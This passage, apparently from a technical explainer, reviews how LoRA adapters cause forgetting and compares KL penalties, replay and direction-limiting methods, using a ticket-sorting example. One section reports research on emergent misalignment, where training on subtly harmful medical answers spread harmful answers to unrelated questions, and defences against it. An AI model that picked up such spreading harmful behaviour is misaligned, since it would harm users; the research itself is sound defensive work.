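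*D2LoRA* (Seraj, Mohajeri and Dousti, 2025) warms up the adapter by training it for one epoch on about 40,000 general conversations and instructions, then continues training it on the target task. The warm-up is meant to reduce the number of task examples the adapter needs by moving its matrices away from their uninformative starting values.

They tested this with rank-16 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics problems after supervised training.

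| Task examples | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74.5 | 75.8 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| LoRA with warm-up | 75.0 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Gain (points) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The warm-up helped most at 1,000 and 2,000 training examples, but the gain there was about equal to the sampling error on a test of roughly 1,300 problems. On writing titles for economics papers, the warm-up raised ROUGE by 2.1 points at 1,000 examples, 0.2 at 5,000 and 1.7 at 7,000. ROUGE measures word overlap with the real title. That test had only 100 titles, which may explain the uneven pattern.

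Seraj and colleagues also report better mathematics scores with warm-up when training on 100 to 1,000 examples using ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The warm-up did not reduce forgetting. Accuracy on school science questions fell as the number of task examples grew, with no significant difference between adapters trained with and without warm-up.

The warm-up may help partly because the effective step size on the task was too small for an ordinary adapter to move far enough in the steps available. It was 1e-6, 200 times smaller than Riemer and colleagues'. The general data also included more than 2,000 examples about mathematics, which may have contributed. A developer with 32 tickets could try a larger learning rate before collecting 40,000 conversations.

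### Paraphrases and facts the model already knows

The choice of training examples can also change what the adapter damages. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer between 1 and 3,000 questions that the model had got wrong. They trained some adapters on the new facts alone. For others, they added one or ten paraphrases of each question, or one or ten facts that the model already knew for each new fact. The study provides rare direct evidence of how training an adapter on fewer than 100 examples affects the model's other knowledge.

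The adapters learned up to 500 new facts almost perfectly in ten epochs, with or without paraphrases or known facts added to the training data. Adding paraphrases sped up learning, while adding known facts slowed it or had no effect. With 3,000 new facts and ten known facts added for each, the adapter had learned only 48% of the new facts when training ended.

To measure the effect on other knowledge, they asked the model 21,036 questions with ten prompts and classified each fact as always, sometimes or never answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of facts that moved to a worse category, then the percentage that moved to a better one.

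| New facts | Nothing added | 1 known fact each | 1 paraphrase each | 10 known facts each | 10 paraphrases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.5 / 2.1 | 18.1 / 5.1 | 15.4 / 4.9 | 15.8 / 6.8 | 18.7 / 3.8 |
| 100 | 17.2 / 6.7 | 15.1 / 8.3 | 15.4 / 7.8 | 18.1 / 7.1 | 20.4 / 6.4 |
| 500 | 19.5 / 9.6 | 19.1 / 10.0 | 19.4 / 10.5 | 21.3 / 8.9 | 25.0 / 7.6 |
| 3,000 | 23.5 / 22.2 | 20.2 / 22.9 | 23.0 / 22.2 | 14.9 / 16.3 | 25.3 / 21.3 |

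With ten new facts, every kind of added training data reduced the damage. Adding one known fact per new fact helped at every size in the table, though only slightly at 500 new facts. Adding ten paraphrases per new fact increased the damage from 100 new facts upwards. With 3,000 new facts and ten known facts for each, the damage was low partly because the adapter learned only half of the new material.

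Adding ten known facts or ten paraphrases for each new fact also caused a significant drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Adapters trained with paraphrases scored better than those trained without them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Pletenev and colleagues trained every adapter for ten epochs, so adapters with more data also trained for more steps. Training took 10 steps for ten facts alone and 70 for ten facts with ten additions each. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the added examples from the effect of longer training.

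The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, usually by saying that it couldn't find the information. In the smallest runs, which trained on ten new facts alone for ten steps, the model never declined, and it answered with the French town "Alençon" 9,393 times in roughly 210,000 replies. The effective step size was 2e-3, ten times that of Riemer and colleagues, so a smaller one might do much less harm. Adding ten known facts for each new one made the answers more varied but did not bring back the refusals.

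For the ticket sorter, paraphrases could weaken accidental cues such as the phone signature if the rewriting changes or removes them. Paraphrases that keep "Sent from my phone" at the end of every technical ticket would reinforce the shortcut. Adding questions that the model already answers correctly is similar to replay, which the next section covers.

### Choosing a checkpoint with 32 validation tickets

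Most of these choices require a comparison on validation data, and a few dozen tickets give a very noisy one. If a model is right with probability a on each new ticket, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n tickets is

√(a(1−a)/n)

For an adapter with a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of accuracy measured on 32 validation examples is about 7.7 points, so its measured accuracy could easily fall anywhere from 60% to 90%.

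Testing two checkpoints on the same tickets removes some of the noise, because only the tickets they disagree on affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on six tickets and the later checkpoint gets four of them right. It scores 6.3 points higher, but if each disagreement were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would happen about 69% of the time.

Picking the checkpoint with the best validation score also makes that score too optimistic to report as the adapter's accuracy. With 16 labels per class, *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* tried two learning rates and checked each run every 100 steps for 1,000 steps, which gives 20 candidates. If all 20 had a true accuracy of 75% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 88% on 32 examples on average. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. To measure the adapter's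 accuracy, the company needs tickets that played no part in the choice, and it can get them by labelling some of next week's.

Cross-validation uses every labeled ticket for both training and testing. The developer divides the labeled tickets into five groups, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been the test set. With 32 training and 32 validation tickets, this gives 64 held-out predictions and reduces the standard error to about 5.4 points. Those predictions come from several adapters, so they are better for choosing settings, such as the learning rate, than for picking one saved checkpoint.

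The method with the computed classifier uses cross-validation in this way. Adding cross-validation barely changed accuracy on new examples from the same source, but it raised a film-review classifier's accuracy on reviews from other sources from 82.1% to 92.5%. That test used 8,192 training examples, and the researchers had already seen the problem in the other sources' test results. Even so, it shows that two classifiers with equal validation scores can differ greatly on text from a new source. A sorter that relies on the phone signature could have the same weakness.

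With this much noise, it makes sense to compare a few very different settings instead of many similar ones. If two checkpoints score within a ticket or two of each other, the earlier one is safer because it has had less time to memorise the training set and move away from the base model.

### Baselines and checks

An adapter's accuracy shows whether training helped only when compared with the base model's accuracy on the same tickets, using a clear prompt and no examples. On the film reviews above, RoBERTa-large scored 92.9% without a trained classifier. It compared its scores for words that fit a good or a bad review, and the 64 training examples served only to calibrate those scores. The LoRA adapter trained on the same 64 examples scored 88.5%, less than the base model.

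The next comparison is the base model with the training tickets in its prompt. Bohnet and colleagues found that adding examples sometimes lowered accuracy, as it did on graduate-level science beyond 16 examples, so a smaller selection is worth trying as well as all 32. If the adapter doesn't clearly beat the better of these two baselines, the company has little reason to accept the risk of forgetting.

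The developer should also train the adapter several times with different random seeds, because few-shot methods differ greatly in stability. With 32 film-review sentences, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a standard deviation across runs of 1.2 points for their adapter method and 8.3 points for learned prompts, whose worst run scored 56.0%. If each run also uses a different selection of the labelled tickets, the spread includes the effect of which tickets were chosen for training. LoRA's standard deviation on film reviews was 3.6 points, so even an average over five runs would have a standard error of about 1.6 points.

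Finally, the adapted model needs a test on work other than ticket sorting, with the base model's score for comparison. Pletenev and colleagues' adapters answered all ten new questions correctly but gave worse answers to thousands of others, and a test on the ten alone would not have shown the decline. A useful test set for the company might include contracts to summarise, factual questions with known answers, instructions that require a particular format, and a few questions the model should decline to answer.

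## Can a penalty or replayed text keep the adapter close to the base model?

Both methods can keep the adapter close to the base model, at least in runs with 1,000 or more training examples. A KL penalty raises the training loss when the adapted model's predictions move away from the base model's, and replay mixes general text into the training data. In the most direct test, a weak penalty plus replay removed about four fifths of the forgetting without measurably hurting performance on the target task. Penalties that were too strong stopped the adapter from learning.

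### The penalty on a single ticket

Besides the plain LoRA runs described earlier, Riemer and colleagues trained adapters on this loss:

loss = −ln p(y) + β · KL(p ‖ q)

Here y is the correct next token, p holds the adapted model's probabilities for the next token, and q holds the base model's. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

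summed over every token t. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

Suppose "technical" and "billing" are the only tokens. For one ticket, the training label is "technical", but the base model gives it a probability of 20%. The table shows the loss as the adapter raises that probability.

| Adapted probability of "technical" | Cross-entropy, −ln p(y) | KL | Total, β = 0.1 | Total, β = 1 |
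|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0.916 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 1.146 | 0.220 | 1.251 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 1.540 | 0.164 | 1.550 |

With β = 0.1, the total loss keeps falling until the model is more than 99.9% confident. With β = 1, the loss is lowest at 58% confidence, so training leaves the model unsure.

The penalty depends on the order of p and q. KL(p ‖ q) weights each token by the adapted model's probability, so it mainly penalizes words that the base model would hardly ever produce. On this ticket it cannot exceed −ln 0.2, or 1.61. KL(q ‖ p) weights each token by the base model's probability and grows without limit as the adapted model's probability for a word that is likely under the base model approaches zero. When the adapted model gives "technical" a probability of 99.9%, KL(p ‖ q) is 1.60 and KL(q ‖ p) is 5.03.

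Full fine-tuning needs a second, frozen copy of the model to supply q, which takes about 16 GB for 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each. With an adapter, the same frozen weights give q when the adapter is off, so the penalty needs almost no extra memory. It does need an extra pass through the model. The adapter changes the input to every later layer, so the frozen layers have to process the text twice, even though Riemer and colleagues expect the extra pass to add little computation with LoRA. For 32 tickets, the developer can avoid most of the extra computation by computing q once and storing it, because it never changes during training.

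### Results with 1,000 examples

Riemer and colleagues tried three values of β, with and without replay. The figures are averages over their four model sizes.

| Remedy | General ability lost (points) | Gain on target task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| β = 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| β = 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay, one general text per example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Replay and β = 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
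| Replay and β = 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The weakest penalty nearly halved the forgetting, and the strongest prevented all of it but also most of the learning. Combining replay with β = 0.001 looks like the best compromise, although with both, the smallest model lost 1.3 points and the largest still lost 5.3. Tripling the replay text lowered the average loss only from 2.8 to 2.0, and using seven texts per example lowered it no further.

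The gain of 2.7 at β = 0.001 is too close to 2.5 to show that the penalty improves learning. Riemer and colleagues argue that it might, because it discourages a model from relying on accidental features of the prompt. However, in the earlier toy example of the ticket sorter, a rule based on the phone signature and a rule based on content give the same predictions on all eight tickets, so they incur the same penalty. There, the penalty can help only by keeping the adapter's changes small enough that the base model's own scores still determine how the next billing complaint sent from a phone is sorted.

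Computing the penalty on unlabelled tickets as well should work better, because the signature rule, unlike the content rule, departs from the base model's predictions on billing complaints sent from phones. None of the studies in this section tried this.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested β in more detail in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained LoRA adapters on 5,400 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, because such training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The share of harmful answers to medical questions shows how well the adapter learned its task, and the share on unrelated questions shows how far the change spread.

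| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, medical (%) | 51.7 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 35.8 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Harmful answers, unrelated (%) | 19.8 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At β = 0.03 the spread halved and the adapter learned its task fully, but at 0.3 the adapter learned almost nothing. The useful range is therefore narrow, though each result comes from a single run.

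### What to replay

Riemer and colleagues had no access to Qwen's pretraining data, so they replayed passages from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and trained on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Replaying one passage per training example doubles the training compute. They also tried text written by the model itself but couldn't get it to vary enough.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They used another developer's pretraining data as substitute text for replay. Replaying it with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay, but a KL(q ‖ p) penalty on the same data almost eliminated the forgetting. Their explanation is that the next-token loss makes the model learn a new body of text, while the penalty only requires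 its predictions to stay the same. Riemer and colleagues trained their adapters on only about 1,000 passages, perhaps too few for this to matter.

Marek and colleagues also got useful text from the model itself. Given only the marker that opens a document, it generated research abstracts, stories and code. On text sampled from the base model, the next-token loss equals, on average, KL(q ‖ p) plus a constant. The loss is noisier than the KL computed directly, because each position supplies one sampled token instead of the full set of probabilities.

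A theoretical result supports computing the penalty on general text instead of the target task's inputs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that, for a small update, the rise in loss on an old task is at most a constant times the KL divergence measured on that task's prompts. Divergence on the new task's inputs is a less reliable sign of forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), it rose with forgetting on one dataset but often fell as forgetting increased on another. Each comparison had only six runs.

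Replay sometimes does little to prevent forgetting and lowers scores on the target task. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes full fine-tuning of a Qwen2.5 model on Brazilian clinical guidelines, with and without an equal amount of general web text. Replay raised the average on general and related medical tests only from 66.9 to 67.4, compared with 68.8 for the base model. It also lowered one of the two target scores from 69.6 to 63.8, and its benefit shrank as the training data grew. However, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a finding by Kotha and Liang that replaying generic pretraining data can improve the target task by as much as having up to 2.06 times the task data.

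For a chat model, ordinary chat examples can serve the same purpose. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% harmless questions and answers into the medical training data, the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions fell from 19.8% to 4.4%, and the adapter still learned its task.

### When the base model is confidently wrong

The two-token example also shows why a strong penalty blocks learning. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

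ln(p/(1−p)) = ln(q/(1−q)) + 1/(βp)

where p and q are now the two models' probabilities for the correct label. The penalty lets the adapter raise the log-odds of the correct label by 1/(βp) and no more. That is plenty if the base model is merely unsure, but it may be too little if the base model starts from near certainty in the wrong answer.

| Base probability of the correct label | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
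|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adapted probability, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 89% | 69% |
| Best adapted probability, β = 1 | 58% | 28% | 14% | 9% |

To expose this problem, Kaczér and colleagues trained adapters on 9,000 arithmetic problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that "+" meant multiply and "×" meant add. Without a penalty, the adapter solved 30.0% of new problems. With β = 0.1, it solved none, the same as the base model. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the penalty raised accuracy from 37.0% to 48.2%.

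The penalty also did no harm on questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The base model gave no exactly correct answers, ordinary LoRA reached 41.6% and LoRA with the penalty reached 44.6%. The penalty therefore doesn't necessarily hurt learning on an unfamiliar task. The swapped symbols were probably harder because the base model assigned a high probability to a different answer.

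A failure at β = 0.1 is more severe than the table implies, and Riemer and colleagues' adapters also lost most of their gain at that value. The table assumes that training can move each prediction freely and has time to finish. The code may also matter. If it averages the cross-entropy over a 200-token answer but sums the KL terms, β = 0.1 acts like β = 20. A value of β taken from a paper is therefore only a starting point.

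Like Lin and colleagues' analysis of "hard" tokens, *MixSD* (2026) proposes that forgetting comes mainly from training tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. If so, the penalty limits learning from the tokens that cause the most forgetting, but those tokens also carry the most new information.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, argue that pulling the model towards a fixed reference, the base model, conflicts more and more with the task as the model learns. They instead fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, then train the original in rounds, each time towards a blend of its current predictions and the copy's. With this method, a 3-billion-weight model's score on synthetic school mathematics rose from 18.4% to 93.6%, while its general score fell from 57.1% to 53.3%. Training at a low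 learning rate did about as well on the mathematics but lowered the general score to 49.6%.

These were full fine-tuning runs, and the method is weak on small datasets. With exact fitting, the rounds converge to the fine-tuned copy, so if that copy learned the phone signature from 32 tickets, the model learns it too, only more slowly.

A simpler fix for the ticket sorter may be to add one sentence to the prompt stating the company's labelling rule. Suppose the company files every crash on the payment page under "billing", while the base model is almost certain that a crash is "technical". With the rule in the prompt, the base model's prediction should shift towards "billing", so the penalty no longer pushes the adapter away from that label. This is an inference.

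### The base model as a prior

Riemer and colleagues interpret the KL penalty as a Bayesian prior, which describes what adapters are plausible before seeing the data. Minimising the loss then finds the most probable adapter given the data, under a prior proportional to exp(−β · KL). This prior is highest when the adapted model predicts exactly what the base model does.

For two labels, the reverse form KL(q ‖ p) makes this concrete. Suppose the model can't tell n tickets apart, and k of them have the label "technical". Minimising the total cross-entropy plus m times the penalty gives

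p = (k + mq)/(n + m)

The base model's prediction counts as much as m imaginary tickets. With q = 20% and m = 10, two real tickets labelled "technical" raise the probability of that label only to 33%, but a hundred raise it to 93%. The model should move further from its original prediction as the number of examples grows.

Ordinary training code averages the loss over the n real examples, so a penalty worth m imaginary examples has a weight β of m/n. A β of 0.01 is worth ten imaginary examples in a run with 1,000 real ones, but only about a third of one in a run with 32. Keeping the penalty worth ten examples in the smaller run would take a β of about 0.3. With fewer examples, the same trust in the base model needs a larger β, but the calculation ignores differences between examples, so it is a less reliable guide to how much larger.

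### Protecting the weights that matter most

For small updates, Riemer and colleagues note, the KL penalty is approximately a quadratic penalty on the weight changes, and it is steepest for changes that affect the predictions most. LaLoRA, the method introduced in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, builds such a penalty directly:

loss = cross-entropy + (c/2) Σ hᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Here wᵢ is an adapter weight, wᵢ⁰ is its starting value, hᵢ is its estimated importance to earlier abilities, and c sets the overall strength.

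Before training, the developer attaches a fresh adapter and runs a little general data through the model. For each adapter weight, the method computes how strongly a small change would affect the probability of the correct answers, and squares the result to get hᵢ. The developer then trains on the target task as usual, with the penalty added. The researchers used one batch of four examples from each of three tests of common sense and science. Computing the hᵢ values took under a second per test, and the penalty added 0.006 seconds to each training step.

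Because B starts at zero, every weight in A gets an importance of exactly zero, and the penalty restrains only B. In the paper's measurements, 60% of the adapter's weights had zero importance, which matches A's share of the weights in this setup. With the penalty, these weights moved slightly more than in ordinary LoRA, while the most important tenth moved about 110 times less.

The table shows accuracy in percent after 15 epochs on the GSM8K set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, averaged over three seeds. The base model was Llama-3.2-3B. The equal penalty treats every adapter weight as equally important.

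| Method | General tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Equal penalty, moderate | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| Equal penalty, strong | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, c = 10 | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| LaLoRA, c = 10,000 | 65.2 | 25.8 |
| LaLoRA, c = 1,000,000 | 65.9 | 22.3 |

LaLoRA kept 4.3 points more general ability than LoRA at c = 10,000, with no loss in mathematics. The equal penalty could match this only by losing several points on the target task. But the equal penalty also restrained A, so the comparison doesn't show whether LaLoRA's advantage comes from its importance estimates or from leaving A free. Applying an equal penalty to B alone would test this.

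On Llama-3.1-8B, LaLoRA raised the general score from 61.6% to 70.6% and the mathematics score from 34.9% to 40.9%. The best equal penalty came closer to LaLoRA on this model, reaching 70.0% and 37.6%.

The three general tests in these results also supplied the data for the importance estimates, which favours the method. As a partial check, the researchers estimated importance from only one test, and forgetting still fell on all three. But none of the tests covers instruction following or writing, so a company that cares about contract summaries should include some in the general data.

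### From 1,000 examples to 32 tickets

None of these experiments used fewer than 1,000 training examples. LaLoRA's importance estimates and the replay text don't depend on the number of tickets, so these methods seem more likely to work with only 32 tickets than a penalty computed on the tickets alone. If that penalty covers only the answer and each answer is a one-word label, it applies to 32 positions, one per ticket. On 32 general passages of 512 tokens each, it would apply to more than 16,000.

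If a few-shot run uses the next-token loss on the same 32 passages and repeats them as often as the tickets, the adapter may start to memorise them. To reduce this risk, the developer can draw new passages on each pass or use the KL penalty, which does not reward memorising them.

A validation set of 32 tickets is too small to choose β precisely, but the company can measure drift from the base model without labels. It can run a few hundred old contracts and emails through the model with the adapter on and off, and compute the average KL divergence per token. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports 48 fine-tuning settings, with and without LoRA, most of which ended with a divergence between 0.02 and 0.3. Above 0.3, the model's helpfulness score collapsed. Those runs used far larger datasets and a different model, so 0.3 is better treated as a warning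 level than as a target. Among settings that sort new tickets about equally well, the company should prefer the one with the least drift on its own documents.

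## Can limiting the directions of the update protect general ability?

Limiting the directions of the update can protect general ability, but in published tests the protection is partial and depends heavily on the model. The methods below restrict the update itself so that it has little effect on the inputs that general tasks produce, whereas a KL penalty or replay changes the training objective.

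### Updates that general text never meets

LoRA's update, BAx, is zero for any input x that A maps to zero, whatever B contains. These inputs make up A's null space. If every input from general text lay in that null space, training on tickets could change B by any amount without changing the layer's output on general text.

Limiting the direction of v can protect general text, as a two-dimensional example shows. Take the rank-one adapter from earlier, which adds u(v·x), and suppose that general text always produces the input (1, 0) while a technical ticket produces (0.6, 0.8). If training sets v to (0.6, 0.8), the adapter adds u for the ticket and 0.6u for general text. If v is instead fixed at (0, 1), the adapter adds 0.8u for the ticket and nothing for general text. Making u a quarter larger brings the amount added for the ticket back to its original size.

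The trouble starts when billing tickets produce (−0.6, 0.8). The table shows how much of u each input receives.

| Input | v = (1, 0) | v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| General text, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Technical ticket, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Billing ticket, (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The two kinds of ticket differ only along the direction general text lies along. With v = (1, 0), the adapter can separate them, but it pushes general text hardest. With v = (0, 1), general text is safe, but both kinds of ticket get the same push, so the adapter can't learn to tell them apart. The adapter could still teach the model to reply with a label and leave the choice of label to the frozen weights.

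Real tasks overlap like this because customers write tickets in ordinary English, and the model presumably recognises "invoice" in a ticket much as it does in a contract. Partial overlap also makes small errors worse. If a ticket's input is (0.98, 0.2), the protected adapter needs a u five times larger to have its full effect. A general input that differs slightly from (1, 0), such as (0.995, 0.1), then gets half the original push.

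### Estimating the null space from sample text

In *LoRA-Null*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 256 questions from Natural Questions through the frozen model and recorded the inputs to each layer. They found the directions in which those inputs were weakest and used them to initialize A. One version of the method then trains both A and B, while the other freezes A so that the update stays within those directions.

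Limiting the update to the weakest directions protects general ability only approximately, because those directions are rarely completely unused. A small sample of text may not use some directions that other text can use.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 mathematics questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. All adapters have rank 128 except the last, whose higher rank gives it as many trainable weights as ordinary LoRA.

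| Method | Trivia | Natural Questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.5 | 18.8 | not reported |
| LoRA | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| Random A, frozen | 45.0 | 3.1 | 35.6 |
| LoRA-Null, A trained | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 51.0 | 9.8 | 39.7 |
| LoRA-Null, A frozen, rank 235 | 51.2 | 9.7 | 45.0 |

The two rank-128 adapters with a frozen A differ only in their directions, and the chosen directions scored higher than random ones on all three tests. Freezing A lowered the mathematics score by almost five points at rank 128, but using the higher rank recovered the loss. The model still lost about half its score on Natural Questions, the dataset that the protected directions came from. Some of that loss may come from a change in how the model words its answers, since the test requires an exact match.

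### When a low-rank update can keep the old task

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) calculated how much an adapter forgets in a simplified linear model. The model starts with weights that solve an old task perfectly and is then trained on a new one. Each task has its own set of input directions that carry signal, and the other directions carry only weak noise.

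On the new task, then, the old task's directions contain nothing but noise. The old weights turn this noise into errors, so training removes them. Full fine-tuning removes them all, and the loss on the old task rises to at least C, the loss of a model that always outputs zero. A LoRA update of rank r can't remove that much. If fitting the new task takes r₀ directions, only the spare rank, r − r₀, is left to erase old weights. The loss on the old task is then at most about

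C · (r − r₀) / D

where D is the intrinsic dimension of the old weights, the sum of their squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. D is high when the old ability is spread evenly over many directions. With a spare rank of 10, the limit is about 8% of C if D is 118.5 and about 65% if D is 15.5. The rank also can't be too small, because an update can't fit a new task whose own intrinsic dimension is far above r.

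The result needs three assumptions:

- The signals of the two tasks lie in perpendicular directions.
- Each task has some noise, but far less than the other task's signal.
- The strongest old direction isn't too strong relative to the weakest new one. Their ratio must be smaller than the new task's ratio of signal to noise.

The assumption that the signals are perpendicular is the hardest to accept, since the tickets in the example above violate it. The analysis also assumes unlimited data and training to convergence, so it doesn't cover overfitting to 32 tickets.

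Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments partly fit the theory. Training rank-1 adapters made reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion weights refuse harmful requests with little loss of reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off with a smaller model that had been tuned to follow instructions. They suggest this is because following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, which is plausible, but they infer it from how complex the two abilities seem. If they are right, the ticket company has more to worry about, because summarising a contract on request requires following instructions.

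### SC-LoRA: choosing where the adapter starts

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, choose directions in a layer's output instead of its input. They look for directions in which the new task produces large outputs and the knowledge worth keeping produces small ones. Each candidate direction gets the score

(1 − β) · (new task's average squared output) − β · (general text's average squared output)

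and the method takes the r perpendicular directions with the highest total. This β is a balance between 0 and 1, not the strength of a KL penalty. Suppose that tickets score 4 and general text 6 along one direction, and 1 and 0.1 along another. With β = 0 the first wins, by 4 to 1. With β = 0.5 it scores −1 and the other wins with 0.45.

The method uses the chosen directions as the columns of B and sets A so that BAx equals the part of the original output that lies along them. It then subtracts BA from the frozen matrix. This leaves the model's output unchanged at the start, but training acts mainly on a part of the output that the model hardly uses on general text.

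The method needs samples of both kinds of text, and the researchers used 256 of each. It adds up the outputs over all the tokens in a sample, so 32 tickets would give only 32 vectors. By that arithmetic, the tickets could inform at most 32 directions, and at a rank of 128, at least 96 directions would carry no information about the tickets.

The main experiment trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on 100,000 mathematics problems, at rank 128 and with one random seed. World knowledge is measured by the average score on three question-answering tests.

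| Method | World knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.8 | not reported |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.4 | 50.3 |
| LoRA | 18.3 | 41.8 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0 | 18.9 | 53.5 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.5 | 21.2 | 53.4 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.8 | 22.7 | 52.5 |

Raising β from 0 to 0.8 more than halved the loss of knowledge and lowered the mathematics score by one point. Ordinary LoRA trailed far behind in mathematics, perhaps because its learning rate was too low, but another experiment suggests that a higher rate wouldn't have closed the gap. Luo, Kuang and colleagues used LoRA at three learning rates to train a chat model on 25,600 examples, 1% of which were harmful answers. The highest rate raised the mathematics score from 31.7% to 41.9%, but it also raised the share of replies with the worst harm rating from 1.2% to 41.5%. SC-LoRA with β = 0.9 scored 45.3% in mathematics and kept the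 harmful share at 1.2%, the same as before training.

The SC-LoRA paper acknowledges that the method sets only the starting point of A and B, which then train without any constraint, so the protection can fade on harder tasks or in longer runs. For example, the Natural Questions score fell from 18.9% to 10.6% in a run of about 780 steps, even with β = 0.8. Nobody has tested how quickly the protection fades when training repeats the same 32 tickets.

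### KeepLoRA and PiSSA: the strong and weak parts of the weights

*KeepLoRA* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) needs no general text because it takes the protected directions from the frozen weights. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition and protects the input directions of the strongest pieces. It then computes the gradient of the new task's loss at the first training step, removes the part that lies in the protected directions, and builds A from the strongest directions that remain. A stays frozen and only B is trained, so the update can't enter the protected directions however long training lasts.

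The idea comes from an image recognition experiment in which researchers rebuilt the attention weights of a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) from only their strongest components. Accuracy held up on general images but fell sharply on most specialised image sets. The researchers concluded that the strong components hold general knowledge and the weak ones hold specialised knowledge.

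It's less clear that this works for text. Contracts may also use some of the weak directions, and B can grow there without limit, perhaps enough to create an intruder dimension. The first gradient from 32 tickets would contain the phone signature along with the real signal, so freezing A could keep the shortcut in the adapter.

PiSSA does nearly the opposite. To speed up learning, it moves the strongest pieces out of the frozen matrix and into its adapter, then trains them directly. MiLoRA starts its adapter from the weakest pieces but trains A, which KeepLoRA freezes.

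### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies the frozen matrix by a trainable rotation R:

W = W₀R, where RᵀR = I

The layer rotates its input with a matrix R and then applies the original weights. To keep R a rotation during training, the method computes it as (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, where Q is a matrix whose entries change sign when its rows and columns are swapped. In two dimensions, Q has one free number, a, and R turns every input by 2 arctan(a), so a = 0.1 gives a turn of about 11 degrees. In a real layer, R consists of small blocks that each mix a limited number of input components, which reduces the number of trainable weights.

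A rotation doesn't protect general text the way a null space does. The 11-degree turn moves the general input (1, 0) to about (0.98, 0.20), so the layer's output changes too. But a rotation keeps the length of every input and the angle between any two of them. It also leaves the singular values of W₀ unchanged, so unlike LoRA, it can't make the layer amplify any direction more than the layer already amplified its strongest one.

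### Comparing the methods on 50,000 mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues included these methods in the comparison of adapters described earlier. The table shows each method's change from the base model, in points, after supervised training on 50,000 mathematics problems. VeRA trains only small scaling vectors between fixed random matrices, so it has less than a tenth as many trainable weights as the others.

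| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, general | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.17 | −7.75 | −3.73 | −16.46 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | +5.23 | −3.22 | −12.60 | −12.29 |
| Orthogonal, blocks of 32 | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.80 | −12.30 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | +9.23 | −22.19 | −27.13 | −43.29 |
| MiLoRA, rank 8 | +7.30 | −9.35 | −4.20 | −17.44 |
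| VeRA | +4.13 | +0.28 | +1.00 | −6.24 |

On Qwen, KeepLoRA forgot less than half as much as LoRA but also learned less. *KeepLoRA++* reports that the successor method learned individual tasks about as well as LoRA, but on image tasks for vision-language models. MiLoRA forgot slightly more than LoRA, which suggests that starting the update in the weak directions does little to prevent forgetting unless the method also keeps it there.

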